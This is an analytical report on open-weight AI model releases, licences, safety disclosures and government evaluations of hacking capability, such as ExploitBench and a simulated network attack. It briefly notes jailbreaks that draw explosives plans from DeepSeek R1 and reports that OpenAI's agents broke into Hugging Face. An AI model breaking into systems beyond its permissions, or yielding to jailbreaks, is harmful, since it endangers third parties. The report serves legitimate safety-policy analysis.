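| Z.ai's results | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding flaws) | 77.2% | 80.0% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench (turning flaws into attacks) | 24.4% | 32.2% | 54.4% | 78.0% |

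Nobody had independently verified the figures for GLM-5.3 when it launched, according to CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*. If the figures are right, the delay mostly withheld an improvement in building attacks, because Kimi K3 was already public and nearly as good at finding flaws.

In the model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai writes that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that the model became better at exploiting them than the company had intended. The card contains no results from the security review. It lists the same two scores that Z.ai had announced before the review, so either the published model was just as good at hacking as before or Z.ai didn't measure it again.

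Z.ai had also promised to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users, which it can do on its own servers. But if the published weights contain the same abilities, anyone who removes the model's refusals can use those abilities without being verified. Z.ai acknowledged at launch that it would lose control once the weights were public.

The warnings to affected organisations are easier to check, because Z.ai keeps a public register of software flaws. On 18 August it listed 2,436 findings in 269 open-source projects, 1,097 of them critical or high-severity, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. Only 53 were public. The other 2,383 were under embargo, which normally means that the finder tells the software's maintainers privately and gives them time to fix the flaw before announcing it. The register doesn't show how many flaws the maintainers had fixed by the time the weights came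 out. It also overstates what the model did, because several security teams contributed findings and one company, Clouditera Security, submitted 56% of them.

In Commey's baseline case, a two-week delay would give selected defenders about a 9% chance of finishing their software repairs before the release and before adversaries found a substitute. Three days into the delay, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to GLM-5.3's launch page and warned that open models with this level of skill would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with Z.ai, and OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face the month before.

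Z.ai published the weights of a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, while the larger model's weights were still due. Its reasoning for holding back the larger model implies that releasing Flash was safe only if Flash was clearly worse at hacking.

### Conditions in the licence

Z.ai published GLM-5.3 under a stricter licence than its earlier models. GLM-5.2 had the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and sell a model with almost no conditions. Brand and Lambert (2026) report in *Latest open artifacts (#24)* that under the GLM-5.3 licence, companies that sell access to models must pass a security review by Z.ai if they and their affiliates take in more than $10 billion a year.

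The condition does little to prevent misuse, because it exempts small hosts with no security staff or reputation to protect, while companies with $10 billion in revenue already have both. It mainly gives Z.ai some power over the largest cloud companies, which are also the competitors most able to take its customers.

Other Chinese developers have tightened their licences in more openly commercial ways. Moonshot asked only that very successful products display the model's name when they used Kimi K2, but for K3 it requires a separate agreement from any company that sells access to models and takes in more than $20 million a year. MiniMax sets a revenue threshold for M3 and prohibits certain uses. According to BestHub, a site for programmers, the licence for its earlier M2.7 was stricter and required written permission for any commercial use. Google and Meta have meanwhile moved to Apache 2.0,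 a permissive licence similar to the MIT licence.

A licence restrains companies that want to obey the law, so it can reasonably protect revenue, but it does little to stop criminals or foreign armed forces. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that people in China used Meta's open models for military purposes even though the licence forbade it.

### Meta and Alibaba change direction

Meta had published the weights of its Llama models since 2023, but it kept Muse Spark's weights private in April 2026. The public could use Spark in Meta's app and on its website, while only selected users got API access. In August, Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer. Press reports give the dates of both decisions but don't establish why Meta made them.

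Keeping Spark's weights private stopped other companies from offering the model and also limited misuse, so Meta could have had either a commercial or a safety motive. It returned to open weights four months later, so it probably had not given up on them as a matter of principle. Its approach looks more like OpenAI's, which is to keep one model private and give another away. Competition may have influenced the timing, since Glimmer appeared within weeks of Kimi K3's weights. In July the Stanford computer scientist James Landay had told Scientific American that he expected Chinese developers and smaller American ones to push the leading companies towards releasing better open models. But Meta can't have trained Glimmer in response to K3 in so short a time, so K3 affected at most its decision to publish the model.

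Alibaba has changed direction on releasing weights more than once. It withheld the weights of Qwen3-Max in September 2025 and of Qwen 3.6-Plus the following spring. Three days after Kimi K3's launch, it previewed Qwen3.8-Max, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, and promised to publish the weights, which it did by early September under a custom licence. Brand and Lambert called the release surprising and noted that the model performed worse than others of its size. On 16 November, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without weights.

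Bloomberg's Ding and Anderson link that last decision to draft export rules the Chinese government published in October, which could limit the use of "world-leading" models abroad. They quote no explanation from Alibaba. The draft can't be the whole reason, because Alibaba was already withholding its best models a year earlier. The draft also didn't stop Moonshot from publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, then the leading open model, on 4 November.

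Revenue explains more of Alibaba's record. The company runs a large cloud business, so it needs outside hosts less than Moonshot does, and it loses paying customers when other clouds offer its models. On this reading, Alibaba's unusual decision was to open Qwen3.8-Max, which it announced just as K3 was attracting worldwide attention. The draft may then have made it easier for Alibaba to return to its old practice.

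### Less hacking ability in Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

According to Ding and Anderson, Tencent reduced the hacking functions of Hy4 before releasing it in November 2026, and Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Both claims rest on their report, which includes no statement from Moonshot and no test scores from before and after the changes. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said at an event that month that models would become capable enough at hacking, and soon at biology, to do real harm.

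Government pressure would explain the timing well. The October draft would ban the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks, and published weights are available abroad. A company that wants to keep publishing weights therefore has an obvious reason to make its model worse at such attacks. It may also have wanted to avoid bad publicity, because the security company CrowdStrike had reported in October that hackers used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries.

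If the draft prompted the changes, they probably came late in training. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro at most about a month after the draft, too soon to have filtered the training data and retrained a large model from scratch. It could have used that month to train the model to refuse more requests or to drop hacking exercises from the last stage of training, but an attacker could reverse those changes more easily. Both companies may instead have started making the changes before the draft, in which case it can't have been their original reason.

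It is also unclear how much Moonshot gave up, since K3 was already poor at exploiting flaws. Tencent had released a preview of Hy4 by early September, so anyone who downloaded that version still has whatever hacking ability Tencent later removed.

### The decisions compared

| Release | What the developer held back | Reason it gave | What the timing suggests | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, 5 August 2025 | Weights, for about three weeks after the second delay | More safety tests | Safety work did take place; competition with Kimi K2 may also have mattered | OpenAI staff, quoted in the press |
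| Muse Spark, April 2026 | All weights; Muse Glimmer opened in August | Unclear | Commercial choice of which model to keep private | Press reports |
| Kimi K3, 16 July 2026 | Weights, for 11 days | Preparing hosts and software | Engineering | Moonshot's launch post |
| GLM-5.3, 14 August 2026 | Weights, for about two weeks | Security review | Safety, with some commercial benefit | Z.ai's announcement and model card; press reports |
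| Kimi K3.1 Pro, 4 November 2026 | Some hacking ability | None quoted | Government pressure | One press report |
| Hy4, November 2026 | Some hacking ability | General concern about harm | Government pressure | One press report |
| Qwen4-Max, 16 November 2026 | All weights | None quoted | Revenue, perhaps reinforced by government pressure | Press reports |

OpenAI and Z.ai, the two developers that gave a specific safety reason for a delay, both released their weights within about three weeks. Alibaba's restriction is the longest-lasting and the least connected with safety.

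### Whether one developer's restraint spreads

OpenAI's delay in 2025 didn't slow its competitors. Moonshot published Kimi K2 that same week, and Alibaba published Qwen3 Thinking before gpt-oss came out.

Restricted access to hacking models spread in 2026. Anthropic and then OpenAI had already limited theirs to approved partners when Z.ai announced a programme for verified users in August. But Z.ai rejected the idea that access should stay restricted. It presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to Anthropic's Mythos, argued that small security teams and open-source programmers should have such tools too, and lifted most of its restrictions within weeks. Anthropic's and OpenAI's restrictions have no end date.

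It is harder to tell whether Z.ai then influenced Tencent and Moonshot. Both acted about three months after Z.ai did, but both had just seen the same government draft, which would have given them a reason to act even if Z.ai had published GLM-5.3 immediately. Their measures also differed from Z.ai's, since Ding and Anderson describe reduced abilities in the two companies' models, not a security review before release. Ding and Anderson don't describe DeepSeek, whose model the hackers in CrowdStrike's report had used, as holding anything back.

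Developers watch one another closely, but they have most visibly copied commercial terms in licences. Z.ai's condition for large hosts repeats most of the wording that Moonshot had used a month earlier, including the phrase "over any consecutive 12 months". Permissive licences spread in much the same way. After DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence in January 2025, many Chinese developers adopted MIT or Apache 2.0, according to Brand and Lambert.

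Developers outside China would provide a better test. The Chinese draft doesn't apply to Mistral or Amazon, so if they also began to delay weights for security reviews or make their open models worse at hacking, the example set by Z.ai and Tencent would be a more likely cause.

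## What developers disclose about safety

Most public data on the safety of AI models comes from developers' own tests, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Developers report these tests mainly in model cards and technical reports, and they choose what to include beyond anything the law requires.

### What a useful disclosure contains

A useful disclosure lets a reader follow the developer's reasoning from the tests to the decision to release. The fullest examples concern closed models. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly assessment by a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, collects many of them:

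| Item | What a reader needs to know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Whether the developer tested the model it released | Google changed Gemini 3.1 Pro after its last safety tests, and described the changes |
| Threats | Which harms the developer considered | Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.7 separately for help with known and with new biological weapons |
| Methods | What tools the model had, and whether it could refuse | Meta also tested a version of Muse Spark trained to comply with every request |
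| Baselines | How experts or other models do on the same test | On OpenAI's test of faulty laboratory protocols, a strong expert scores 36.4% |
| Results | The scores, including unwelcome ones | Opus 4.7 solved 96% of a set of hacking exercises at the first try, so Anthropic called the set too easy |
| Safeguards | What stops misuse, and how well it works | OpenAI pays outsiders to find prompts that defeat GPT-5.5's biology safeguards |
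| Reason for release | Why the remaining risk is acceptable | Meta rated Muse Spark high-risk in chemistry and biology without safeguards, and moderate or lower with them |

Meta's reason for releasing Muse Spark would not have worked for an open-weight model, because it depended on safeguards that users could have removed.

Readers can learn little about risk from a test score unless the developer explains what it means. CyberGym, for example, tests whether a model can reproduce known software flaws across 1,507 tasks. Anthropic used it to assess the risk from Opus 4.7. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) lists it with two other hacking tests among the model's abilities as an agent, next to its programming tests. Z.ai reported that GLM-5 scored 43.2% on it, but the Future of Life Institute didn't count this as risk assessment. A high score can be a sign of danger, but it can also attract security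 companies that want a capable model. To make the score useful for judging risk, a developer has to say in advance what score would worry it and what it would then do.

The length of a model card is a poor guide to its quality, though a very short card can't cover all seven items. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a catalogue of 28 cards, lists the one for OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra at 28,000 words.

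### What ten popular model families reported in 2025

Casper and colleagues surveyed what open-weight developers had published about safeguards suited to open weights. From the organisations that had released a general-purpose model in 2025, they chose the ten with the most downloads on Hugging Face, using figures from 15 October that year. They then read the technical report or model card for each organisation's most downloaded model family.

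They looked for five kinds of safeguard. Three were removing hazardous material from the training data, training the model to resist tampering, and testing it after tampering. The others were releasing it in stages, and provenance methods, which help people trace where a model came from and how others have changed it. Casper and colleagues recorded how much each developer had written about each one:

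| Model family | Developer | Safety-related data curation | Tampering tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.3 | IBM | A section | No mention |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | A paragraph | A separate paper |
| Nemotron-Nano | Nvidia | A paragraph | No mention |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | A paragraph | No mention |
| Gemma 3 | Google | 1–3 sentences | No mention |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 1–3 sentences | No mention |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | No mention | No mention |
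| GLM-4.5 | Z.ai | No mention | No mention |
| EXAONE-Deep | LG AI Research | No mention | No mention |
| Llada-8B | GSAI-ML | No mention | No mention |

None of the ten mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged release or provenance.

Casper and colleagues caution that developers marked "no mention" may have used these methods without writing about them, while others may not think the methods work well enough to use. The survey also left out safeguards that aren't specific to open weights, so it didn't count the guard models from Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia, or Google's testing of Gemma 3's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google reported that this knowledge was low.

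The survey measured how much developers wrote about their safeguards, not whether the safeguards worked. For example, OpenAI's paragraph on data curation describes filtering that seemed to make little difference when OpenAI tested gpt-oss. Some of the other passages describe safety training late in development, which an attacker can undo more easily than filtering.

Developers of image and video models reported even less. Casper and colleagues examined six models that people commonly use to make deepfakes. Only Black Forest Labs, which developed FLUX, and Alibaba, which developed Wan2.x, mentioned removing data for safety reasons. The developers of the other four models, including Tencent's HunyuanVideo, did not.

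Publishing weights makes some claims easier to check. Anyone with enough computing power can repeat a developer's test on an open-weight model, even if the developer objects. But outsiders can't confirm that a developer removed hazardous documents from the training data unless they can see that data. Researchers are working on "proof of training", cryptographic records that could show how a developer trained a model without revealing the data. Casper and colleagues report that producing such a proof for a large model still takes far too much computing.

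Developers could publish their training data. Mozilla describes how a Swiss public consortium released the weights, data and training code of its national model. The consortium used public supercomputers and had no business to protect from rivals. A commercial developer that did the same would show competitors how it built its model and might expose itself to copyright lawsuits.

### DeepSeek's later safety report on R1

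In September 2025, eight months after releasing R1's weights, DeepSeek published more about the model's safety in supplementary material to a paper on R1 in *Nature*. The material compares R1 with other models on public and in-house safety tests, in several languages and under jailbreak attacks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals.

DeepSeek rated R1's safety as moderate on its own, about level with the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and much better when combined with DeepSeek's separate risk-control system. The moderate rating applies when someone downloads the weights and runs them without that system.

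In its R1 paper, DeepSeek acknowledges that a jailbreak could get the model to produce plans for making explosives, that better reasoning could make such plans more practical, and that fine-tuning could weaken the model's protections. But its tests mainly measure whether R1 gives unsafe answers, and don't show how much R1 could help someone who already knows some biology or hacking.

*Nature*'s own news report says that DeepSeek added detail about safety in response to peer reviewers. If so, peer review led DeepSeek to disclose information that its competitors and customers had not prompted it to share. Few other developers have put a major model through peer review, which is too slow to inform a decision about release.

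### How the transparency index scores open developers

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their data, computing, models and the models' effects. The researchers ask each company to write a report on its flagship model. If a company doesn't, they gather the information themselves, partly with an AI agent. The third and latest edition, from December 2025, covers 13 companies.

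The five companies scored on open-weight models did better on average than the eight scored on closed ones, largely because IBM got 95 points. DeepSeek (32), Meta (31) and Alibaba (26) averaged about 30, well below the overall average of roughly 41.

IBM also differs from them in selling mainly to other businesses. The four companies in the index that do so disclosed much more than the rest, and scored around five times as many points on data, computing and other inputs to training. Banks and hospitals often have to document the software they buy, so a company that wants to sell to them has a commercial reason to disclose. Competition can therefore encourage transparency when buyers ask for it, though four companies are too few to show that this explains the difference.

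Companies' average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to Stanford University (2025). This is weak evidence that competition made companies more secretive, because the researchers had also made several indicators harder to meet and added four companies with low scores. Those four companies, DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney, average 21.5 points. Without them, the 2025 average would be about 49.

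Even so, tougher indicators can't easily explain why Meta fell from 60 to 31 while IBM and another company, Writer, improved. Mistral fell further, from 55 to 18, but its two scores are for different kinds of model. The 2024 score is for Mistral 7B, whose weights anyone can download. The 2025 score is for Mistral Medium 3, a closed model, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). OpenAI's and Google's scores are also for closed models, o3 and Gemini, rather than for their open-weight models, gpt-oss and Gemma.

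Of the companies that the researchers contacted, 30% agreed to submit reports, down from 74% the year before. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral didn't submit reports. Submitting one probably helps a company's score, since the report can include facts the company had not published before.

### How the safety index grades them

The Future of Life Institute's index covers safety practices more directly. For the July 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on nine companies until 3 June and sorted it under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best. A company's overall score is the average of its six area scores on the US grade-point scale, where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

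| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | D- |
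| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | D- |

The four companies that got an F for risk assessment all publish the weights of some of their models, but the table doesn't show that open-weight developers are less careful in general. OpenAI, Google and Meta publish weights too, but their risk assessment grades are based on the closed models GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Muse Spark. The index has no grades for Moonshot, Tencent, Nvidia or Amazon, and it came too early to cover GLM-5.3 or Muse Glimmer.

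The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor safety work from good work that a company keeps private. It also can't verify what companies claim. Z.ai may have gained from being the only one of the five lowest-ranked companies to answer the institute's questionnaire. The reviewers found Z.ai more open than its Chinese peers, and credited Alibaba with disclosing more than the other peers did about its models' tendency to misbehave.

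The grade for information sharing also depends on more than disclosure. One of its ten indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Another is how the company engages with proposed safety laws. A company that published every test result could therefore still lose credit for disagreeing with the institute about policy.

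The two indices rank DeepSeek differently because one measures transparency and the other measures safety. DeepSeek gets slightly more points than Meta for transparency but a much lower grade for safety. It discloses a lot about how its models work but little about how people might misuse them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), for example, compares V4 Pro with Gemini 3.1 Pro on 527 report-writing tasks in Chinese. According to the safety index, DeepSeek mentions no biological, chemical or cyber risk assessment for V4.

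### What recent releases came with

The documents for recent releases differ in what developers use their evidence for, as well as in how much they publish. Muse Spark is closed and appears here for comparison:

| Model | Evidence on dangerous abilities | What the developer used it for |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss, 2025 | Tests in biology and hacking, including after malicious fine-tuning, compared with o3 and open rivals | Deciding whether to release the weights |
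| Muse Spark, 2026 | Tests in biology, chemistry and hacking, with and without refusals | Choosing safeguards and deciding whether to release the model |
| GLM-5.3, 2026 | Two hacking scores and a statement that the ability grew faster than Z.ai expected | Explaining a delay, and advertising the model |
| GLM-5, 2026 | One hacking score | Showing ability |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 2026 | Three hacking tests | Showing ability |
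| Kimi K3, 2026 | A warning in the launch post that the model may take unexpected decisions | Advising users |
| DeepSeek V4, Qwen 3.5 Max and Mistral Large 3 | None found by Future of Life Institute | – |

Among the entries for open-weight models, OpenAI's evidence on gpt-oss is the oldest and the only one that covers most of the seven items in a useful disclosure. Other developers have since released more capable models and published less evidence about them, so OpenAI's example has not become a standard that competitors feel they must match.

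Z.ai has moved towards fuller disclosure. Its 2025 report on GLM-4.5 mentioned none of the five safeguards in Casper and colleagues' survey. A year later the company publicly explained why it was delaying the release of GLM-5.3's weights, though it didn't publish the results of its security review.

Developers that publish safety results also risk scrutiny that silent developers avoid. When Meta reported that Muse Spark was high-risk without safeguards, it gave critics and regulators a reason to worry about Meta. They have no similar statement to cite about DeepSeek V4, even if V4 would have earned the same rating. As long as disclosure is voluntary, a competitor can make its model look safer by not testing it.

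### Voluntary commitments

Many developers have promised to disclose more than they do. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu), agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute reported that Z.ai still had no published framework, and urged Mistral to publish a full one. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) reported that Z.ai had indicated it was working on a plan for existential risk. In the next edition, reviewers called Z.ai's approach of leaving such risks to the government "complete passivity".

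In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed separate safety commitments drawn up by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a Chinese industry body with government backing. They agreed to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them, protect data and be more open about safety. DeepSeek's *Nature* paper partly fulfils the last promise, while the lack of risk assessments for V4 conflicts with its aim. The pledge doesn't specify which results a company has to publish or when, so neither clearly keeps or breaks it.

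In July 2025, Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published a more precise Chinese template, the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. The framework sets two thresholds for each danger. A model that crosses the "yellow line" needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If it crosses the "red line", the developer should suspend development or release.

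Shanghai AI Laboratory then tested a range of recent open and closed models against these lines. It concluded that none had crossed a red line or the yellow line for hacking, but it couldn't rule out that most had crossed the yellow line in biology and chemistry. Those results are more than a year old, and Z.ai's own scores for GLM-5.3 suggest that the hacking finding is out of date.

The framework shows that Chinese researchers have a method companies could adopt, but there is little sign that the main companies have publicly adopted it. A year after the framework came out, the Future of Life Institute was still recommending that Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek each publish a full safety framework.

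The institute cautions against reading this as indifference. Chinese companies must file security assessments with regulators before offering many AI services to the public, so they may disclose more to the government than to their users. The institute also notes that no binding national rule in China explicitly covers dangers such as biological weapons, so the filings may contain little about them.

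The index's reviewers found that four Western developers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had also weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have built a lasting replacement.

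### Disclosure duties in Europe and California

The European Union and California have both made some disclosure compulsory, including for open-weight developers:

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models with the strictest duties | Those trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, or that the European Commission designates | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, by a company with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
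| Who gets the safety results | Mainly the EU's AI Office | The public, in summary |
| Exemption for open models | Yes, from some duties, for less powerful models | None |
| Foreign developers | Covered if they offer the model in the EU | No exemption |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

The AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to have a copyright policy and to publish a summary of its training data. It must also keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on the model. A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from these last two duties. If it is based outside the EU, it also doesn't have to appoint a representative there.

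These exemptions end when a model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The developer must then test the model, including by attacking it, and must reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A voluntary code of practice explains how to do this. It calls for reproducible tests at least as good as the state of the art, but most of the results go to the AI Office, not the public.

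Commercial conditions in a licence can also disqualify a developer from the exemption. The European Commission's guidelines exclude from it licences that restrict use by large customers or require a separate commercial licence for some uses. That probably rules out Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, whose licences put extra conditions on large hosting companies. It may also rule out Mistral Medium 3.5, whose modified MIT licence treats companies differently depending on their revenue, according to Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026). A developer that tightens its licence to protect its income against rivals may therefore have to disclose more.

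Companies that signed the code tend to score slightly higher for transparency, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), although Mistral signed it and scored 18. The pattern doesn't show that signing made companies more open, since those that already disclosed a lot had less to lose by signing.

SB 53 requires more public disclosure. A large developer must publish a safety framework. Before or when it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Under the law, a developer releases a model when it lets others use, modify or copy it, so publishing the weights qualifies. New York and Illinois have passed laws with nearly identical wording. Developers with less than $500 million in revenue whose models are equally powerful only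 have to publish basic facts, such as a model's intended uses and the restrictions on it.

Both laws depend on how much computing went into training, and many open models use too little to qualify. A common estimate of that computing is six times the number of weights the model uses for each token, multiplied by the number of tokens in its training data. DeepSeek built R1 on a model that uses 37 billion weights per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the Californian one, so SB 53 would not have required DeepSeek to publish any safety results for R1.

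Newer open models are larger, and some have probably crossed the European threshold. To cross California's threshold, a model that uses 50 billion weights per token would have to be trained on about 330 trillion tokens, more than twenty times as many as R1's base model. Chinese developers that are short of chips have good reason to avoid training runs that large. As they become more efficient, they can release more capable models without having to disclose the risks in California.

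Enforcement abroad is also difficult. The AI Office can restrict a model's sale in the EU or order its withdrawal, and California's attorney general can sue. These powers could put pressure on a company with customers or offices in the EU or California, but could do little about a foreign start-up that has already published its weights and earns its money elsewhere.

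## Safety tests by governments and independent groups

Government institutes and private groups also test open-weight models, sometimes for dangers that the developer's documents don't cover. Z.ai reported no scores for GLM-5.2 on hacking, safeguards or resistance to attacks on AI agents, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which gives scores for all three.

Most outside tests measure a model's capability (whether it can do a harmful task), refusals (whether it declines to do one when asked) or resistance to hijacking (whether a third party can make it act against its user). A model can do well on one of these and badly on another, so a single verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" means little.

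### How an outside test works

The evaluator first has to get the model running. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers instead of using Z.ai's hosted service. It warns that tests of the hosted service might give different results, especially for safeguards, because an operator can add filters. CAISI used the compressed version of the weights, which takes up half as much memory as the other version, because Z.ai appeared to serve it to customers. As with DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI checked its set-up by reproducing some of the developer's published scores.

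The wording of the prompt can change a model's score. When CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics, GLM-5.2's scores fell by 5 to 10%.

For hacking and programming tasks, the evaluator connects the model to a program that lets it run commands, read the output and try again. The evaluator also has to decide when to stop it. CAISI does this with a budget of weighted tokens:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × new input + 0.02 × total input

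Suppose a model writes 200,000 tokens and reads 500,000 new ones, but rereads its earlier work so often that its total input reaches 30 million. This counts as 200,000 + 115,000 + 600,000 = 915,000 weighted tokens. CAISI's limit on the hacking exercises is 1 million, so it would soon stop the model. A model that could eventually solve an exercise, but needs more tokens than the limit allows, therefore fails it.

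A higher token limit doesn't always change how models compare. UK AISI gave each model five attempts at its short hacking exercises, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. When it raised the limit to 50 million and used a larger set of exercises, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro still matched the same closed models.

The evaluator also decides which safeguards to leave on. In its capability tests, CAISI switched off the filters around closed American models so that the filters wouldn't hide what the models could do, but it left in place the refusals trained into every model.

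*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested Kimi K3 on Moonshot's own service, with a filter and with the model's step-by-step reasoning turned on, and at another host, with no filter and with the reasoning off. Because the host, the filter and the reasoning setting all changed between the two tests, it is hard to tell which of them caused any difference in the results.

Small differences in score can also come from how a test is set up. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 21.4% on 8 July 2026, with a margin of error of 0.9 points. UK AISI and CAISI gave the same model 24% on 23 July. Neither report explains the change, so a gap of two or three points between rival models is weak evidence that one is more capable.

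### What the tests found about DeepSeek's abilities

In September 2025, CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that V3.1, the best of the DeepSeek models, scored lower than the best American model on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in programming and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. One American model performed about as well as V3.1 for 35% less money.

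By May 2026, when CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the cost comparison had reversed. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American match in ability and price, on five of the seven benchmarks that CAISI could compare. Its scores varied a lot between subjects:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag hacking exercises | 71% | 46% | 32% |
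| Abstract reasoning (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Fixing faults in real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Expert science problems (FrontierScience) | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| School competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100% | 92% | 97% |

V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three of CAISI's mathematics benchmarks, but its hacking score was less than half that of GPT-5.5. CAISI estimated V4 Pro's hacking score from a subset of the exercises, so it is less certain than the other scores. The evaluation covered capability and cost, but didn't test whether V4 Pro refused harmful requests or resisted hijacking.

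### An American open model under the same conditions

OpenAI's gpt-oss allows a comparison between open-weight models from the two countries. CAISI listed it beside Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in an evaluation from late 2025:

| Benchmark | GPT-5 (closed) | gpt-oss | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 65.6 | 42.2 | 50.5 | 36.7 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
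| SWE-Bench Verified (programming) | 63.0 | 42.6 | 56.2 | 54.8 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 71.2 | 83.8 | 79.3 |

gpt-oss scored higher than Kimi K2 Thinking on one of the two hacking benchmarks and lower on the other. It trailed both Chinese models in programming and science. GPT-5 scored highest on every benchmark compared, so looking only at the best American score makes the gap between the two countries seem much larger than the gap between their open models. The comparison was slightly unequal because Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking three months after OpenAI released gpt-oss.

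None of CAISI's published evaluations includes results for a Mistral model, so readers cannot use them to compare European open models with Chinese or American ones.

### Kimi K3's hacking ability

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together and published the results on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot released the weights. They ran only a few tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. UK AISI said it would put K3 through the same exercises as GLM-5.2 once the weights were public.

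The first test was ExploitBench, which contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, then builds the most powerful attack it can. The score includes partial progress, such as crashing V8 or changing its memory. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine.

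K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. The 8-point gap is much larger than the change in GLM-5.2's score between the two July reports, so K3 was probably better at this task. The strongest American models averaged 76.2%, according to ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*.

K3 didn't achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the strongest models achieved it on an average of 20. K3 could often complete part of an attack on V8, but its user would still have had to do the hardest part. But all 41 flaws are in one heavily protected program, and K3 might do better against software that fewer experts have checked.

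The second test was The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack on a company network that UK AISI had already used on GLM-5.2. The model starts with access to the network and must move through about 20 computers, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. With a limit of 100 million tokens, UK AISI and CAISI found that K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the most capable American models reached 28.5.

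K3 completed all 32 steps of the attack in one of its ten attempts. The other nine must have reached about step 15 on average. Four closed models had already completed the attack, and the two most reliable did so in six and seven of ten attempts.

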